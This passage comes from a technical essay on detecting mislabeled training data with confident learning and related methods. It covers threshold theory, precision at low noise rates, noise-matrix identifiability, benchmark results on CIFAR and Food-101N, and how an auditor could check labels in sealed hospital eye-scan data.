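where t(j) is the threshold under ideal probabilities. The error may not carry the prediction across the threshold. The average error is harmless because it raises or lowers the threshold by the same amount. The proof also assumes a large dataset and errors spread symmetrically around their average.

Northcutt and colleagues illustrate the tolerance with an image of a dog labeled "fox". The threshold for dog is 0.8 and the ideal probability is 0.9, so the model's prediction can be too low by almost 0.1. The threshold for fox is 0.6 and the ideal probability is 0.2, so that prediction can be too high by almost 0.4. Within these limits, confident learning counts the image as a dog and flags the label. If the model gives dog only 0.75 and fox 0.20, the image reaches neither threshold and the wrong label stays in the data. The two ideal probabilities add up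 to 1.1, which is impossible for a real classifier, but the example still shows which errors matter.

The tolerance shrinks when there are few wrong labels. Take two equally common classes with the same flip rate r in both directions. The ideal probability of the true class is 1 − r and the threshold is (1 − r)² + r², so the gap between them is r(1 − 2r). This gap is 0.12 at a noise rate of 20% but just under 0.01 at 1%. To catch a wrong label in the cleaner dataset, the model must give the true class a probability of about 0.98, apart from any average error. Most models will miss that on many scans. To cause a false flag, the model must overrate the wrong class by 0.97 at a 1% noise rate, but only by 0.12 at 40%.

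### Which conditions a checker can test

A program running on sealed data can count collisions, because they depend only on the model's probabilities and the thresholds. It can also show that the probabilities are not ideal, because an ideal model would produce only as many different sets of probabilities as there are classes, while a trained model produces a different set for nearly every scan.

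The error bound is harder to test because it involves the ideal probabilities, which depend on the true classes. But if the bound holds, every example reaches the threshold of its true class, so the confident joint counts every example. Uncounted examples, such as scan 9 in the ten-scan example, therefore show that the conditions fail. Counting every example doesn't show that the conditions hold, because a model that has learned one hospital's habitual mistake may confidently place every scan, including the mislabeled ones, in some class.

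That hospital's data also violates a less obvious assumption of the proof, that the average error among examples with a given label equals the average over the whole dataset. If the model reproduces a habitual labeling mistake, its errors are largest on the mislabeled scans. Measuring this would require true labels.

The checker also cannot confirm the row condition from the labels. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, note that in a two-class problem, a noise rate of 80% corresponds to a noise rate of 20% with the class names swapped. Ruling out one of the two requires an outside assumption, such as a noise rate below 50%. That assumption is easy to accept for trained doctors but much harder to accept for a contributor who flips labels deliberately.

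Class-conditional noise is also an assumption about the contributors, and checking it requires either true labels or several independent labels per example. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that human labelling errors depend on the individual example. This is probably true of eye scans, where small lesions are easier to miss than large ones. However, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, because methods built on it have worked even where the noise may vary between examples.

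If one of the theorem's conditions fails, the flags may still be good, but the theorem no longer guarantees that. A checker then has to allow for mistakes by the detector.

### Why most flags on nearly clean data are false

Three numbers determine precision: the noise rate r, the recall c and the false-flag rate f, which is the share of correctly labelled examples that the detector flags. The detector flags a share r × c of the whole dataset correctly and a share (1 − r) × f wrongly, so

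precision = r × c / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

The table applies this to 10,000 labels and a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-flag rate of 0.05.

| Noise rate | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Precision | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 3,200 | 300 | 91% | 35% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but at a noise rate of 1%, about six of every seven flags are false. Half the flags are false when r / (1 − r) equals f / c, which happens here at a noise rate of 5.9%. To reach 80% precision at a noise rate of 1%, the detector would need a false-flag rate of about 0.2%, or 1/25 of its current rate.

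A reviewer can work with a precision of 14%, since checking 575 scans to repair 80 labels takes much less work than checking 10,000. Deleting all the flagged scans reduces the noise rate from 1% to about 0.2%, but it removes 495 correctly labeled scans, or 5% of them, along with the 80 mislabeled ones.

The false-flag rate will not stay at exactly 5% as the noise rate changes, because in confident learning fewer wrong labels usually mean higher thresholds and fewer false flags. Under ideal probabilities there would be no false flags. But real datasets contain correctly labelled scans that look like another grade, and a confident model will flag some of them however careful the graders were. When the noise rate is close to zero, these scans make up nearly all the flags.

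### What the number of flags shows

With the data closed, the checker still knows the share of examples that the detector flagged. The relation to the noise rate that Li and colleagues state follows from counting the correct flags in two ways. As a share of the dataset, they equal the share flagged times precision, and they also equal the noise rate times recall. Therefore

share flagged = noise rate × recall / precision

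The flagged share equals the noise rate when precision and recall are equal. It is too low when precision is higher than recall, and too high when recall is higher. Each row of the next table has a flagged share of 10%.

| Noise rate | Recall | Precision | Kind of detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | Good |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | Flags examples at random |
| 2% | 80% | 16% | Finds most errors, with many false flags |
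| 30% | 32% | 96% | Cautious, misses most errors |

The flagged share alone doesn't show which of these cases holds. A checker who expected about 10% wrong labels might take the figure as confirmation, even if the detector had flagged scans at random.

Li and colleagues tested the flagged share as an estimate of the noise rate on image sets with known errors. After a model had memorised the wrong labels of CIFAR-10, their label-swap audit flagged a share equal to 54–96% of the true noise rate, and at least 93% of its flags were correct. The estimate was too low because precision was higher than recall. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, with a noise rate of 40.2%, one of their two network types reached a recall of 72% and a precision of 97%, which gives a flagged share of about 30% by the identity. On CIFAR-100N, which has the same noise rate but a hundred classes, recall was 45%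 and precision 96%, which gives about 19%. Estimates from the model's predictions and from margins between its features were far worse, at 0–6% when the true rates were 8–58%.

These results suggest that when a fitted model is used on data with many wrong labels, the share of labels the audit flags is a lower bound on the noise rate. This may not hold on nearly clean data, where false flags can push the share above the noise rate. In the 10,000-label example, the detector flags 5.75% of the labels when only 1% are wrong.

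A checker can solve the relation for the noise rate:

r = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

Estimating the noise rate from the flagged share requires the recall and the false-flag rate, which the checker can only guess. If recall is between 50% and 90% and the false-flag rate is between 0% and 5%, a flagged share of 10% is compatible with any noise rate from about 6% to 20%.

### One label per example

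A better detector would not solve the whole problem, because the labels may be compatible with several noise rates. Suppose many scans look the same to the model, and 70% of them are labeled 1 and the rest 0. Liu and colleagues give two explanations for a case like this, and the table adds a third, in which every label is correct.

| | Chance that the true class is 1 | True 1s labelled 0 | True 0s labelled 1 | Wrong labels |
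|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut scans, noisy labels | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Ambiguous scans, some noise | 70% | 10% | 23.3% | 14% |
| Ambiguous scans, clean labels | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In each row, label 1 appears on 70% of the scans. More scans of the same kind would make the estimate of that 70% more precise, but would not show which row is right. If the scans are clear-cut, the 30% labelled 0 are all errors, and deleting them removes only mislabelled scans. If the scans are ambiguous and the labels are clean, deleting the same 30% removes correctly labelled scans that belong in the data.

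A quantity is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of the observed data. *Dual T* (2020) states that the noise matrix is unidentifiable from noisy data without any knowledge of the clean labels. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) shows why by factoring the matrix. If T = T1 × T2, the observed labels fit two explanations equally well, either a noise matrix T or a noise matrix T1 with true classes already mixed by T2, because the labels reflect only the combined effect of ambiguity and error.

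Confident learning appears to avoid this problem because its ideal model gives every scan of a class the same probabilities. That condition excludes inherently ambiguous scans. Every scan is assumed to have one definite true class, which the model should recognise. When a real scan is ambiguous, the theory counts its middling probability as a prediction error.

### Anchor points

An anchor point is an example that certainly belongs to one class. If x is an anchor point for class j, any spread in its labels must come from labelling errors, so the probabilities of its labels are column j of the noise matrix:

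T(i, j) = P(label i, given x)

Anchor points can resolve the 70% example. Suppose 90% of scans that certainly belong to class 1 are labeled 1, and 23.3% of scans that certainly belong to class 0 are also labeled 1. If p is the chance that a disputed scan truly belongs to class 1, then 0.70 = 0.90 × p + 0.233 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.70. In this case the disputed scans are ambiguous, and about 14% of their labels are wrong.

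Nobody has marked the anchor points in a sealed dataset, which are the examples certain to belong to their class. The usual method, as de Juan and colleagues describe it, trains a model on the noisy labels and treats the example with the highest predicted probability for each class as that class's anchor point. This fails if a class has no certain examples. Suppose every label is correct, but even the clearest mild scan has a 10% chance of being moderate. The method will then estimate that graders mislabel 10% of mild scans. Healthy eyes and very advanced disease plausibly have anchor points, but a grade in the middle of a continuous scale may not, and a checker can't tell from the noisy labels whether it does.

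The method also depends on the model's probability for a single example. In the worst case, the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. With α = 1 and ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data, while halving the error of an average over many examples takes only four times as much.

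De Juan and colleagues therefore replace the single anchor point with a group. For each class, they train a classifier to separate its label from all the others, then select the high-scoring examples among which that label is most common, subject to a minimum group size. The label frequencies in this group estimate one column of the matrix. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no entry in the column is off by more than

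2 / g × (R + s) + √(2 × log(K / δ) / m)

Here m is the number of examples in the group and K is the number of classes. R is the smallest share of examples from other classes that any group of the required size could have, and s measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best one. The gap between the diagonal entry and the next largest entry in its row is g. They describe this as the first finite-sample guarantee for estimating the noise matrix.

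For five retinopathy grades, a confidence of 95% and a group of 200 scans, the formula's last term alone is 0.21, or 21 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 3,700 scans in the group, so the five hospitals' 1,000 pooled scans are far too few for a useful guarantee. The formula gives an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller. If the purest possible group still contains 2% of other classes and the gap is 0.8, the first term adds at least another 5 points. Adding more scans of the same kind doesn't remove these points unless a smaller share of the data forms a purer group. Like confident learning, the guarantee also assumes that noise is class-conditional and that the diagonal entry is the largest in its row.

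### Several labels for each example

Additional labels can replace the anchor points. Liu and colleagues prove that three independent noisy labels per example are enough to identify that example's noise matrix, and that fewer are not. The labels must be informative, which for two classes means that they depend on the true class. They determine the matrix only up to an exchange of class names.

With two classes, the checker needs at least three labels per scan because there are three unknowns: the chance that the true class is 1 and the two flip rates. One label per scan gives only one number, the 70%. Two labels give two numbers, the share of scans with two 1s and the share with two 0s, since the remainder is the share that disagree. Three labels give three numbers, the shares with three, two and one 1s. In the 70% example, all three labels would agree on 37% of the scans if the scans were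 clear-cut and the labels noisy, on 65% in the middle case and on 100% if the labels were clean.

This is one of the few remedies a group of hospitals could apply without opening the data to outsiders. Each hospital could ask two more of its own doctors to grade a sample of its scans and send the extra grades into the enclave. But the doctors would have to work independently. If they share a mistaken rule about where moderate disease begins, their labels will agree and the data will look cleaner than they are. A dishonest hospital could also copy the first grade twice.

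When only one label per scan exists, a method can borrow labels from similar scans. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) treats the labels of an example and its two nearest neighbours as three labels of the same example. It estimates the matrix from how often single labels, pairs and triples agree. This requires the three examples to share a true class. The 2022 version of Liu and colleagues' paper reports earlier measurements of how often they do. With features from a network trained on clean labels, the requirement held for more than 99% of examples, but with features from a network trained on noisy labels, it held for mostly around 80%. A checker with sealed data has no clean labels to train on, and can't measure which figure is closer to its own case.

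The estimate depends strongly on the choice of features. Liu and colleagues added 30% asymmetric label noise to CIFAR-10 and estimated the matrix from three sets of features. They measured the average error per matrix entry in percentage points, which cannot exceed 20 for ten classes. Features from a network trained on the noisy labels gave an error of 14.5. Features from SimCLR, which learns from images without labels, reduced it to 4.4, and a method designed to separate independent properties of an image reduced it to 3.7. Liu and colleagues also prove that one noisy label per example is enough to determine the matrix if there are at least as many independent, informative features as classes. A checker in an enclave would do better to take its features from a model trained without the suspect labels.

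All of these estimates assume that the examples analysed together share one noise matrix. If two hospitals make different mistakes, a single matrix for both must be wrong for at least one of them. The checker knows which hospital sent each scan and can estimate a separate matrix for each hospital, but each estimate then uses only a fifth of the data.

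## Experiments with planted label errors

An experimenter can measure a detector's performance exactly by planting label errors. They change some labels in a dataset with trusted labels, list the changes, and run the detector on the altered dataset without giving it the list. Comparing the detector's flags with the list gives its precision, recall and AUC, which a checker cannot calculate for data that nobody can inspect.

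The result depends on how the experimenter picks the new labels. Symmetric noise changes a label to any other class with equal probability, so a cat may be labelled a ship or a frog. Asymmetric noise changes it mostly to particular classes, usually similar ones, so a cat may be labelled a dog. Some tests use real errors and check the results against a better set of labels. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N attach labels from human annotators to photographs that already had labels. Food-101N contains web photographs of dishes labelled with the search term that found them, and people checked some of these labels.

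### The first tests on CIFAR-10

Northcutt and colleagues ran such a test when they introduced confident learning. They changed 20%, 40% or 70% of the training labels of CIFAR-10, removed the flagged images, trained a network on the rest and measured its accuracy on unaltered test images. The table shows results for their default rule when labels could be changed to any other class. They reported precision and recall only for the two lower rates.

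| Noise rate | Precision | Recall | Accuracy, plain training on all labels | Accuracy, flags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 86% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| 40% | 78% | 91% | 60.2% | 86.7% |
| 70% | – | – | 27.0% | 32.4% |

Precision was higher at 40% noise than at 20% because the data contained twice as many wrong labels to find. Judging from the figures, the detector flagged a larger share of the correct labels at the higher rate, about 17% compared with about 11%.

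Some of the gain in accuracy comes from Co-teaching, which the final training also used. Co-teaching without removal reached 81.2% at the lowest noise rate and 62.9% at 40%, so removal accounts for most of the improvement.

With 70% of the labels wrong, no variant of confident learning got above 41.8% accuracy. At that noise level, an image keeps its correct label only 30% of the time on average, so images of some other class may carry a given label more often than images of the right class do. That would break the row condition that both theorems need.

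Northcutt and colleagues also compared the estimated table of given and true labels with the real one. The typical error was 0.004 per cell, almost as large as the average wrong-label cell in a ten-class table with 40% noise, which is 0.0044 (0.4 divided among 90 cells). The estimate of the total noise rate was therefore more useful than most of the single-cell estimates.

### Eleven sets of wrong labels

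Li and colleagues ran a newer comparison using an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and they included human and web labels. For confident learning, they trained four more models by four-fold cross-validation and ran the standard cleanlab software. They scored it on 5,000 training images per setting and averaged five runs. They were testing their own label-swap audit, which uses a finished model's gradients, so they had a reason to favour that method.

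The table gives the results for confident learning. Recall is calculated from the flagged share, noise rate and precision.

| Dataset and kind of error | Wrong labels | Share flagged | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, human | 5.2% | 4.1% | 83% | 66% | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10N, human, mild | 8.3% | 5.8% | 92% | 64% | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10N, human, medium | 16.5% | 14.4% | 94% | 82% | 0.991 |
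| CIFAR-10N, human, worst | 39.4% | 34.3% | 93% | 81% | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100N, human | 41.3% | 34.7% | 84% | 70% | 0.925 |
| Food-101N, web | 19.2% | 19.8% | 46% | 48% | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20.3% | 20.5% | 96% | 97% | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 58.4% | 54.9% | 97% | 91% | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 19.7% | 22.9% | 76% | 89% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 60.4% | 58.7% | 90% | 87% | 0.967 |
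| Food-101, symmetric | 39.8% | 43.4% | 80% | 87% | 0.975 |

Mean precision was 85% and mean AUC was 0.969. The label-swap audit had higher precision (94%) and a slightly lower AUC (0.958). The difference in AUC was not statistically significant.

Confident learning found 87–97% of the symmetric errors but only 64–82% of the human ones. With more noise, the AUC of the ranking fell slightly, while precision, the share of flagged labels that were wrong, stayed level or rose. On CIFAR-100, raising the symmetric noise rate from 20% to 60% lowered the AUC from 0.994 to 0.967 but raised precision from 76% to 90%.

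On Food-101N, the method flagged 19.8% of the photographs and 19.2% had wrong labels, so its estimate of the noise rate was almost perfect. But precision and recall were both just under 50%. The totals nearly matched because the method flagged about as many correct labels as it missed wrong ones. Deleting the flagged photographs would remove correctly labelled photographs making up about 11% of the dataset, and would leave about half of the wrong labels in place.

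Across the 11 settings, the share of labels flagged as wrong ranged from 70% to 116% of the true noise rate. It was below the true rate in every setting with human labels, which suits a checker who wants a lower limit, and above it in four of the other six.

Noise in the images can also distort the estimate. Li and colleagues added grainy noise to held-out images without changing their labels, then applied confident learning to those images alone. It overestimated the label noise rate by up to 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 5 to 29 points on CIFAR-100. If one of the five hospitals has an older camera, its scans could look mislabelled for the same reason.

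### Flags on clean labels

Running a detector on unaltered labels shows how many false flags to expect. Confident learning flagged 0.3% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 0.5% in CIFAR-10H. On CIFAR-100 it flagged 4.6%, which would be 2,300 of the 50,000 training images. CIFAR-100 has many similar classes, such as several kinds of tree, and confident learning flags an image when the model confidently predicts the wrong kind.

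These rates matter most when few labels are wrong. Precision would be about 77% on CIFAR-10 but only 16% on CIFAR-100 if 1% of the labels in each dataset were wrong, the false-flag rates stayed at 0.3% and 4.6%, and recall matched the 20% symmetric setting. These figures are rough because the false-flag rate would change somewhat with the thresholds, but the difference between the datasets is large.

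A checker of sealed data can't repeat this test because it has no clean copy of the labels. It also can't tell whether its data behave more like CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The number of classes is a rough guide, but even a retinopathy scale with five grades has adjacent grades that are easy to confuse.

### Errors that move to a similar class

To create asymmetric noise, Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to a single other class. In CIFAR-10, for example, they relabeled trucks as automobiles, deer as horses, cats as dogs, and dogs as cats. This made 20.1% of the audited labels wrong. In CIFAR-100, they changed labels in every class to another class from the same group, such as another kind of tree, which made 39.9% wrong.

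| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 20.1% | 39.9% |
| Confident learning: AUC | 0.919 | 0.691 |
| Confident learning: precision | 77% | 56% |
| Confident learning: recall | 67% | 67% |
| Confident learning: share flagged | 17.4% | 47.4% |
| Loss after 40 passes: AUC | 0.809 | 0.590 |

With symmetric noise at almost the same rate, confident learning reached an AUC of 0.998 and a precision of 96% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 with the asymmetric errors, its flags were little more than weak evidence that a label was wrong. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 35% of the correct labels. Deleting everything it flagged would remove about half the dataset and lower the share of wrong labels from 40% to 25%.

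The thresholds explain part of the difference. With ideal probabilities, an image in the asymmetric CIFAR-100 test gets 0.60 for its true class and 0.40 for the partner class. Of the images with a given label, 60% belong to that class and 40% are mislabeled images from one other class, so the threshold is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A real model can underrate the true class by only 0.08 before the image drops out of the count. If the same 40% of errors were spread over all 99 other classes, the threshold would be about 0.36 and the model could underrate the true class by 0.24. Similar classes make this worse, because a model is more likely to make large errors between two kinds of tree than between a tree and a bus.

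The early results were more favourable. When Northcutt and colleagues concentrated the errors in fewer pairs of classes, test accuracy at 40% noise only changed from 86.7% to 86.9%. But they chose the pairs at random from only ten classes, so most of the errors were probably still easy to recognise.

Confident learning failed even though the data still contained the information needed to find the errors. On the same CIFAR-100 images, the label-swap audit kept an AUC of 0.935, with a precision of 95%. A checker who relied on confident learning alone would have had no warning, because the share it flagged, 47.4%, looks like a plausible noise rate.

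### When to read the loss

The loss stops revealing wrong labels once a model has memorised them. The table shows the size of this effect in Li and colleagues' experiments, giving the AUC of the loss after 2 and after 40 passes over the data alongside the AUC of confident learning on the same images.

| Labels | Loss after 2 passes | Loss after 40 passes | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, mild | 0.990 | 0.880 | 0.989 |
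| CIFAR-10N, medium | 0.993 | 0.842 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 0.980 | 0.757 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 20% | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 60% | 0.992 | 0.757 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.932 | 0.799 | 0.925 |

In all six cases, the early loss was as good as confident learning or slightly better, and it needed no further models. The late loss was much worse, especially where many labels were wrong. The problem was greater with text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on four datasets with about 37–40% wrong labels. After training, the loss had a mean AUC of 0.564, close to chance.

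Reading the loss as early as possible can also be a mistake, because a model that has just begun to learn gives high losses to correct labels too. After two passes on clean CIFAR-100, the model's predictions disagreed with 8.8% of the labels. On CIFAR-10H, which has only 10,000 training images, they disagreed with 27% of the labels, though only 5.2% were wrong.

Training accuracy on the given labels can be measured without looking at the data, and Li and colleagues suggest it as a guide. If the model reproduces almost every label, it has probably memorised the errors and the loss is no longer useful. Lower accuracy is harder to interpret. After two passes, the model disagreed with about 40% of the "worst" CIFAR-10N labels and about 35% of the Food-101N labels. Nearly 40% of those CIFAR-10N labels were wrong, but only 19% of the Food-101N labels were. The other disagreements came from dishes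 the model hadn't learned yet.

Two passes were enough here because the classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet. A network trained from scratch needs more, and the person checking the labels would have to choose when to stop without knowing which labels are wrong. Averaging over the whole training run avoids that choice.

### The same number of flags for every detector

Pickler and colleagues compared detectors on 17 combinations of dataset and noise. They measured the share of wrong labels that each detector missed. Each detector flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, so this is also the share of its flags that were false. Picking examples at random would miss 91% of the wrong labels at a noise rate of 9%, and 60% at a rate of 40%.

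The table shows some of their results as the percentage of wrong labels missed. Pair-flip noise is asymmetric noise that moves labels only between particular pairs of classes. "Average margin" is the variant of the area under the margin that they recommend. The last two columns show confident learning with cross-validation. The first of these uses the simple rule, which flags any label other than the most probable class, and the second uses the default rule.

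| Dataset and noise | Loss at the last pass | Average margin | Simple rule | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 20% | 9.0 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, pair flip, 20% | 13.3 | 6.1 | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 20% | 12.6 | 9.5 | 13.7 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-100, pair flip, 20% | 49.3 | 17.7 | 63.1 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10N, mild, 9% | 33.9 | 23.4 | 29.5 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst, 40% | 15.8 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 27.8 |
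| Clothing1M, web, 38% | 32.3 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 41.6 |
| Food-101N, web, 19% | 43.8 | 35.1 | 44.5 | 66.3 |

The average margin was best or near the best in every setting. The loss at the last pass did fairly well on symmetric noise, partly because Pickler and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on a noisy validation set was highest, before the networks had memorised everything. This loss did badly on pair flips between CIFAR-100 classes.

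Confident learning has no single best rule. On symmetric CIFAR-100 errors, the default rule missed about 40% and the simple rule missed 14%. On pair flips, the default rule did better, missing 45% while the simple rule missed 63%. A person who can look at a few flagged examples may be able to tell which kind of error is present and choose a rule accordingly, but someone who can't inspect the data has to choose without seeing any examples.

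Fixing the number of flags disadvantages methods that set their own number. If confident learning flags too few examples, the benchmark fills the remaining places almost arbitrarily. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the number of flags each method would have chosen. The average margin still missed fewer errors than the default rule, for instance 14% against 24% on symmetric CIFAR-10 noise. On Clothing1M the two were close, at 50% and 52%.

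The detector's results also depend on how easily a model can learn the data, so the noise rate alone doesn't predict how many errors the detector will miss. On seven tabular datasets, all with 20% symmetric noise, the average margin missed 0.2% of the errors in one about mushrooms, 11% in one about credit card fraud and 31% in one about fetal heart recordings.

The benchmark is easier than a dataset nobody can inspect because the experimenters know the noise rate and assume that a specialist will correctly relabel every flagged example. Under that assumption, a false flag only wastes the specialist's time. If a program deletes the flagged examples instead, each false flag removes a correctly labeled example.

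George and colleagues designed a large benchmark around the steps that follow detection. It covers text and tabular data and gives every detector the same features and the same underlying model. They vary the kind of noise, whether they tune the detector on a clean or a noisy validation set, and whether they remove or relabel flagged examples. The noise is either uniform or produced by hand-written labelling rules. For example, a rule that marks every message containing the word "free" as spam mislabels all the ordinary messages with that word. A model can learn this pattern of errors, so a detector that flags labels to which the model gives a low probability may miss them. George and colleagues also warn that detection may fail if there is too much noise or if the model can't capture its structure.

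### Retraining after removal

A group of hospitals cares about how well the model performs, which the precision and recall of the flags don't measure. Li and colleagues therefore removed the suspect images and retrained the classifier from the same starting point. They did this with the images that confident learning flagged, those with the highest loss in the finished model, and a random selection. The high-loss and random sets were each as large as the set from their label-swap audit, while confident learning determined its own number, which was 1.0 to 2.8 times as large. The table gives accuracy on a test set whose labels they had not altered.

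| Training labels | No removal | Random removal | Highest loss removed | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, mild | 94.6% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 72.1% | 73.0% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 60% | 48.1% | 49.9% | 75.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100N | 68.9% | 68.9% | 73.0% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 20% | 84.8% | 84.5% | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| Food-101N, web | 80.3% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
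| Mean of 11 settings | 77.3% | 77.5% | 85.8% | 90.3% |

Removing the images flagged by confident learning raised accuracy in all 11 settings, by 13 points on average. Removing the images with the highest loss also helped, but less, because the finished model had already fitted many wrong labels. On average, 75% of the images removed for high loss had wrong labels, compared with 85% of those flagged by confident learning.

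The gain in accuracy from removing flagged examples is a poor measure of how many flags were right. On Food-101N, confident learning removed 19.6% of the training images, and accuracy rose by two points even though only 45% of the removed images had wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, removal by loss and by confident learning led to almost the same accuracy, although 83% of the examples flagged by loss and 77% of those flagged by confident learning were mislabeled. The likely reason, according to George and colleagues, is that removing correctly labeled examples does little harm as long as enough similar ones remain. Test accuracy over all classes can hide harm to a group that started with few examples.

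It is less certain how much harm it does to remove flagged images when the data is nearly clean. In their tests on clean labels, Li and colleagues removed only the images that their own audit flagged before retraining. These were at most 1.2% of the images, and accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points. They did not test removing the 4.6% that confident learning flagged in clean CIFAR-100. They also did not retrain on data with asymmetric errors, where confident learning's flags were worst.

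Northcutt and colleagues had earlier retrained on ImageNet and on Amazon reviews. ImageNet contains natural errors, and removing up to about 10% of its training images raised validation accuracy moderately. They estimated that under 4% of the Amazon ratings were wrong, so they built a noisier training set of one million reviews by including those that the five versions of confident learning had already flagged. Accuracy after 50 passes rose from 84.4% to 90.1% with the default rule. This test favours confident learning, however, because the same methods picked the bad reviews and then found them again.

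### Random removal as a control

Deleting examples changes a model even if the detector is useless. Each pass over the smaller training set is shorter, so the model has less time to memorise errors. In the symmetric test with 60% noise, deleting 56% of the images at random raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Without a random-deletion control, an experimenter would credit that gain to the detector.

Random removal leaves the noise rate about the same, so it shows the effect of shrinking the dataset alone. If the detector's flags are no better than random, a model retrained without the flagged examples should perform about as well as one retrained without randomly chosen examples. If it does clearly better, the flagged examples must include a higher proportion of harmful ones than the dataset as a whole. In the ImageNet test, removal by confident learning beat random removal in nearly all cases.

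A checker can make this comparison without opening any records. An enclave can hold the scans, train one model without the flagged scans and another without the same number of random ones, and output only the two accuracies. Random removal is therefore one of the few ways to check a detector when nobody can inspect the data. It requires two extra trainings, and a careful checker would repeat both several times because results vary by chance.

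But the measurement needs test labels, and in a sealed dataset those are noisy too. Random errors in the test labels reduce the gap but don't remove it. With the worst CIFAR-10N labels, accuracy was 73.0% after random removal and 90.5% after confident learning. If 40% of the test labels were wrong at random, the measured accuracies would be about 45% and 55%. The gap would shrink from 17.5 points to just under 10, which is still easy to see.

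Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose one hospital always grades mild disease as moderate, in both its training scans and its test scans. If a detector removes the correctly graded scans that contradict this habit, the model trained on the remaining scans will agree better with the test labels. The checker would then see a gain over random removal even though the model had become worse for patients. Testing each model on the other hospitals' scans, one hospital at a time, would reveal some of this, but not if several hospitals share the habit.

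The random list should also have the same makeup as the flagged list. If 60% of the flags fall on one hospital or one grade, 60% of the random deletions should come from there too. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of removing wrong labels with the effect of changing who is in the data.

### Planted and natural errors

Natural label errors are more common on hard images. In CIFAR-10H, about 51 people labelled each image, and how often they agreed indicates how hard it was. Li and colleagues found that 62% of the wrong labels were on images where fewer than 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the right labels. Symmetric noise affects easy and hard images alike, and wrong labels on easy images are simple to find.

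When people mislabel an image, they also tend to pick a similar class. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels named another class from the same group as the true one. On CIFAR-100 with about 40% wrong labels, confident learning had an AUC of 0.925 for the human labels and 0.691 for planted asymmetric errors. With planted symmetric errors, its AUC was still 0.967 at a noise rate of 60%. Symmetric errors would therefore have overstated how well the method works on these human labels, and asymmetric errors would have greatly understated it.

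Another weakness of planted tests is that they count every unaltered label as correct, yet CIFAR itself contains some errors, as Pickler and colleagues point out. Some of the 4.6% of "false" flags on clean CIFAR-100 may therefore mark real errors, and people would have to look at the images to find out how many.

Most tests with planted errors also use noise rates between 20% and 60%. Even the least noisy dataset that Li and colleagues used had 5.2% wrong labels, so the precision they measured can't be used to estimate precision on a dataset with only 1% or 2%.

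Inside the enclave, a checker could change 50 of the 1,000 pooled labels at random, run the detector and count how many of the 50 it flags. This measures recall for random errors without anyone seeing a scan. It can't measure precision, because nobody knows which of the other flags are right. The measured recall would probably be higher than the recall on real errors, since confident learning found 87–97% of symmetric (random) errors but only 64–82% of human ones. Planting errors that resemble a hospital's real mistakes would give a better figure, but someone would first have to look at the scans to learn what those mistakes are.

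## Studies in which people checked the flags

Real errors come with no list of changed labels, so people have to check the flags, and the unflagged examples too if they want to measure recall. In an early review, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten public test sets. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, cite that review as a successful use of confident learning on several kinds of data, and as evidence that correcting test labels can change how models rank. Later reviewers, including Larson and Leach, had much less success with the method.

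### Person detection

*Wake Vision* (2024) describes a dataset of almost six million photographs for training very small models to tell whether a person is in view. The labels came from Open Images, a public collection in which a program had proposed labels and people had verified many of them. To clean the validation and test sets, Banbury, Njor and colleagues ran confident learning on both and inspected the labels it flagged.

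| Set | Images | Flagged | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 18,582 | 632 | 81 | 12.8% |
| Test | 51,282 | 1,672 | 267 | 16.0% |

About six of every seven flags were false, as the base-rate calculation predicts when few labels are wrong. Some of the false flags were probably on difficult photographs. A model trained on Wake Vision had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.91 for people near the camera and 0.59 for people far away.

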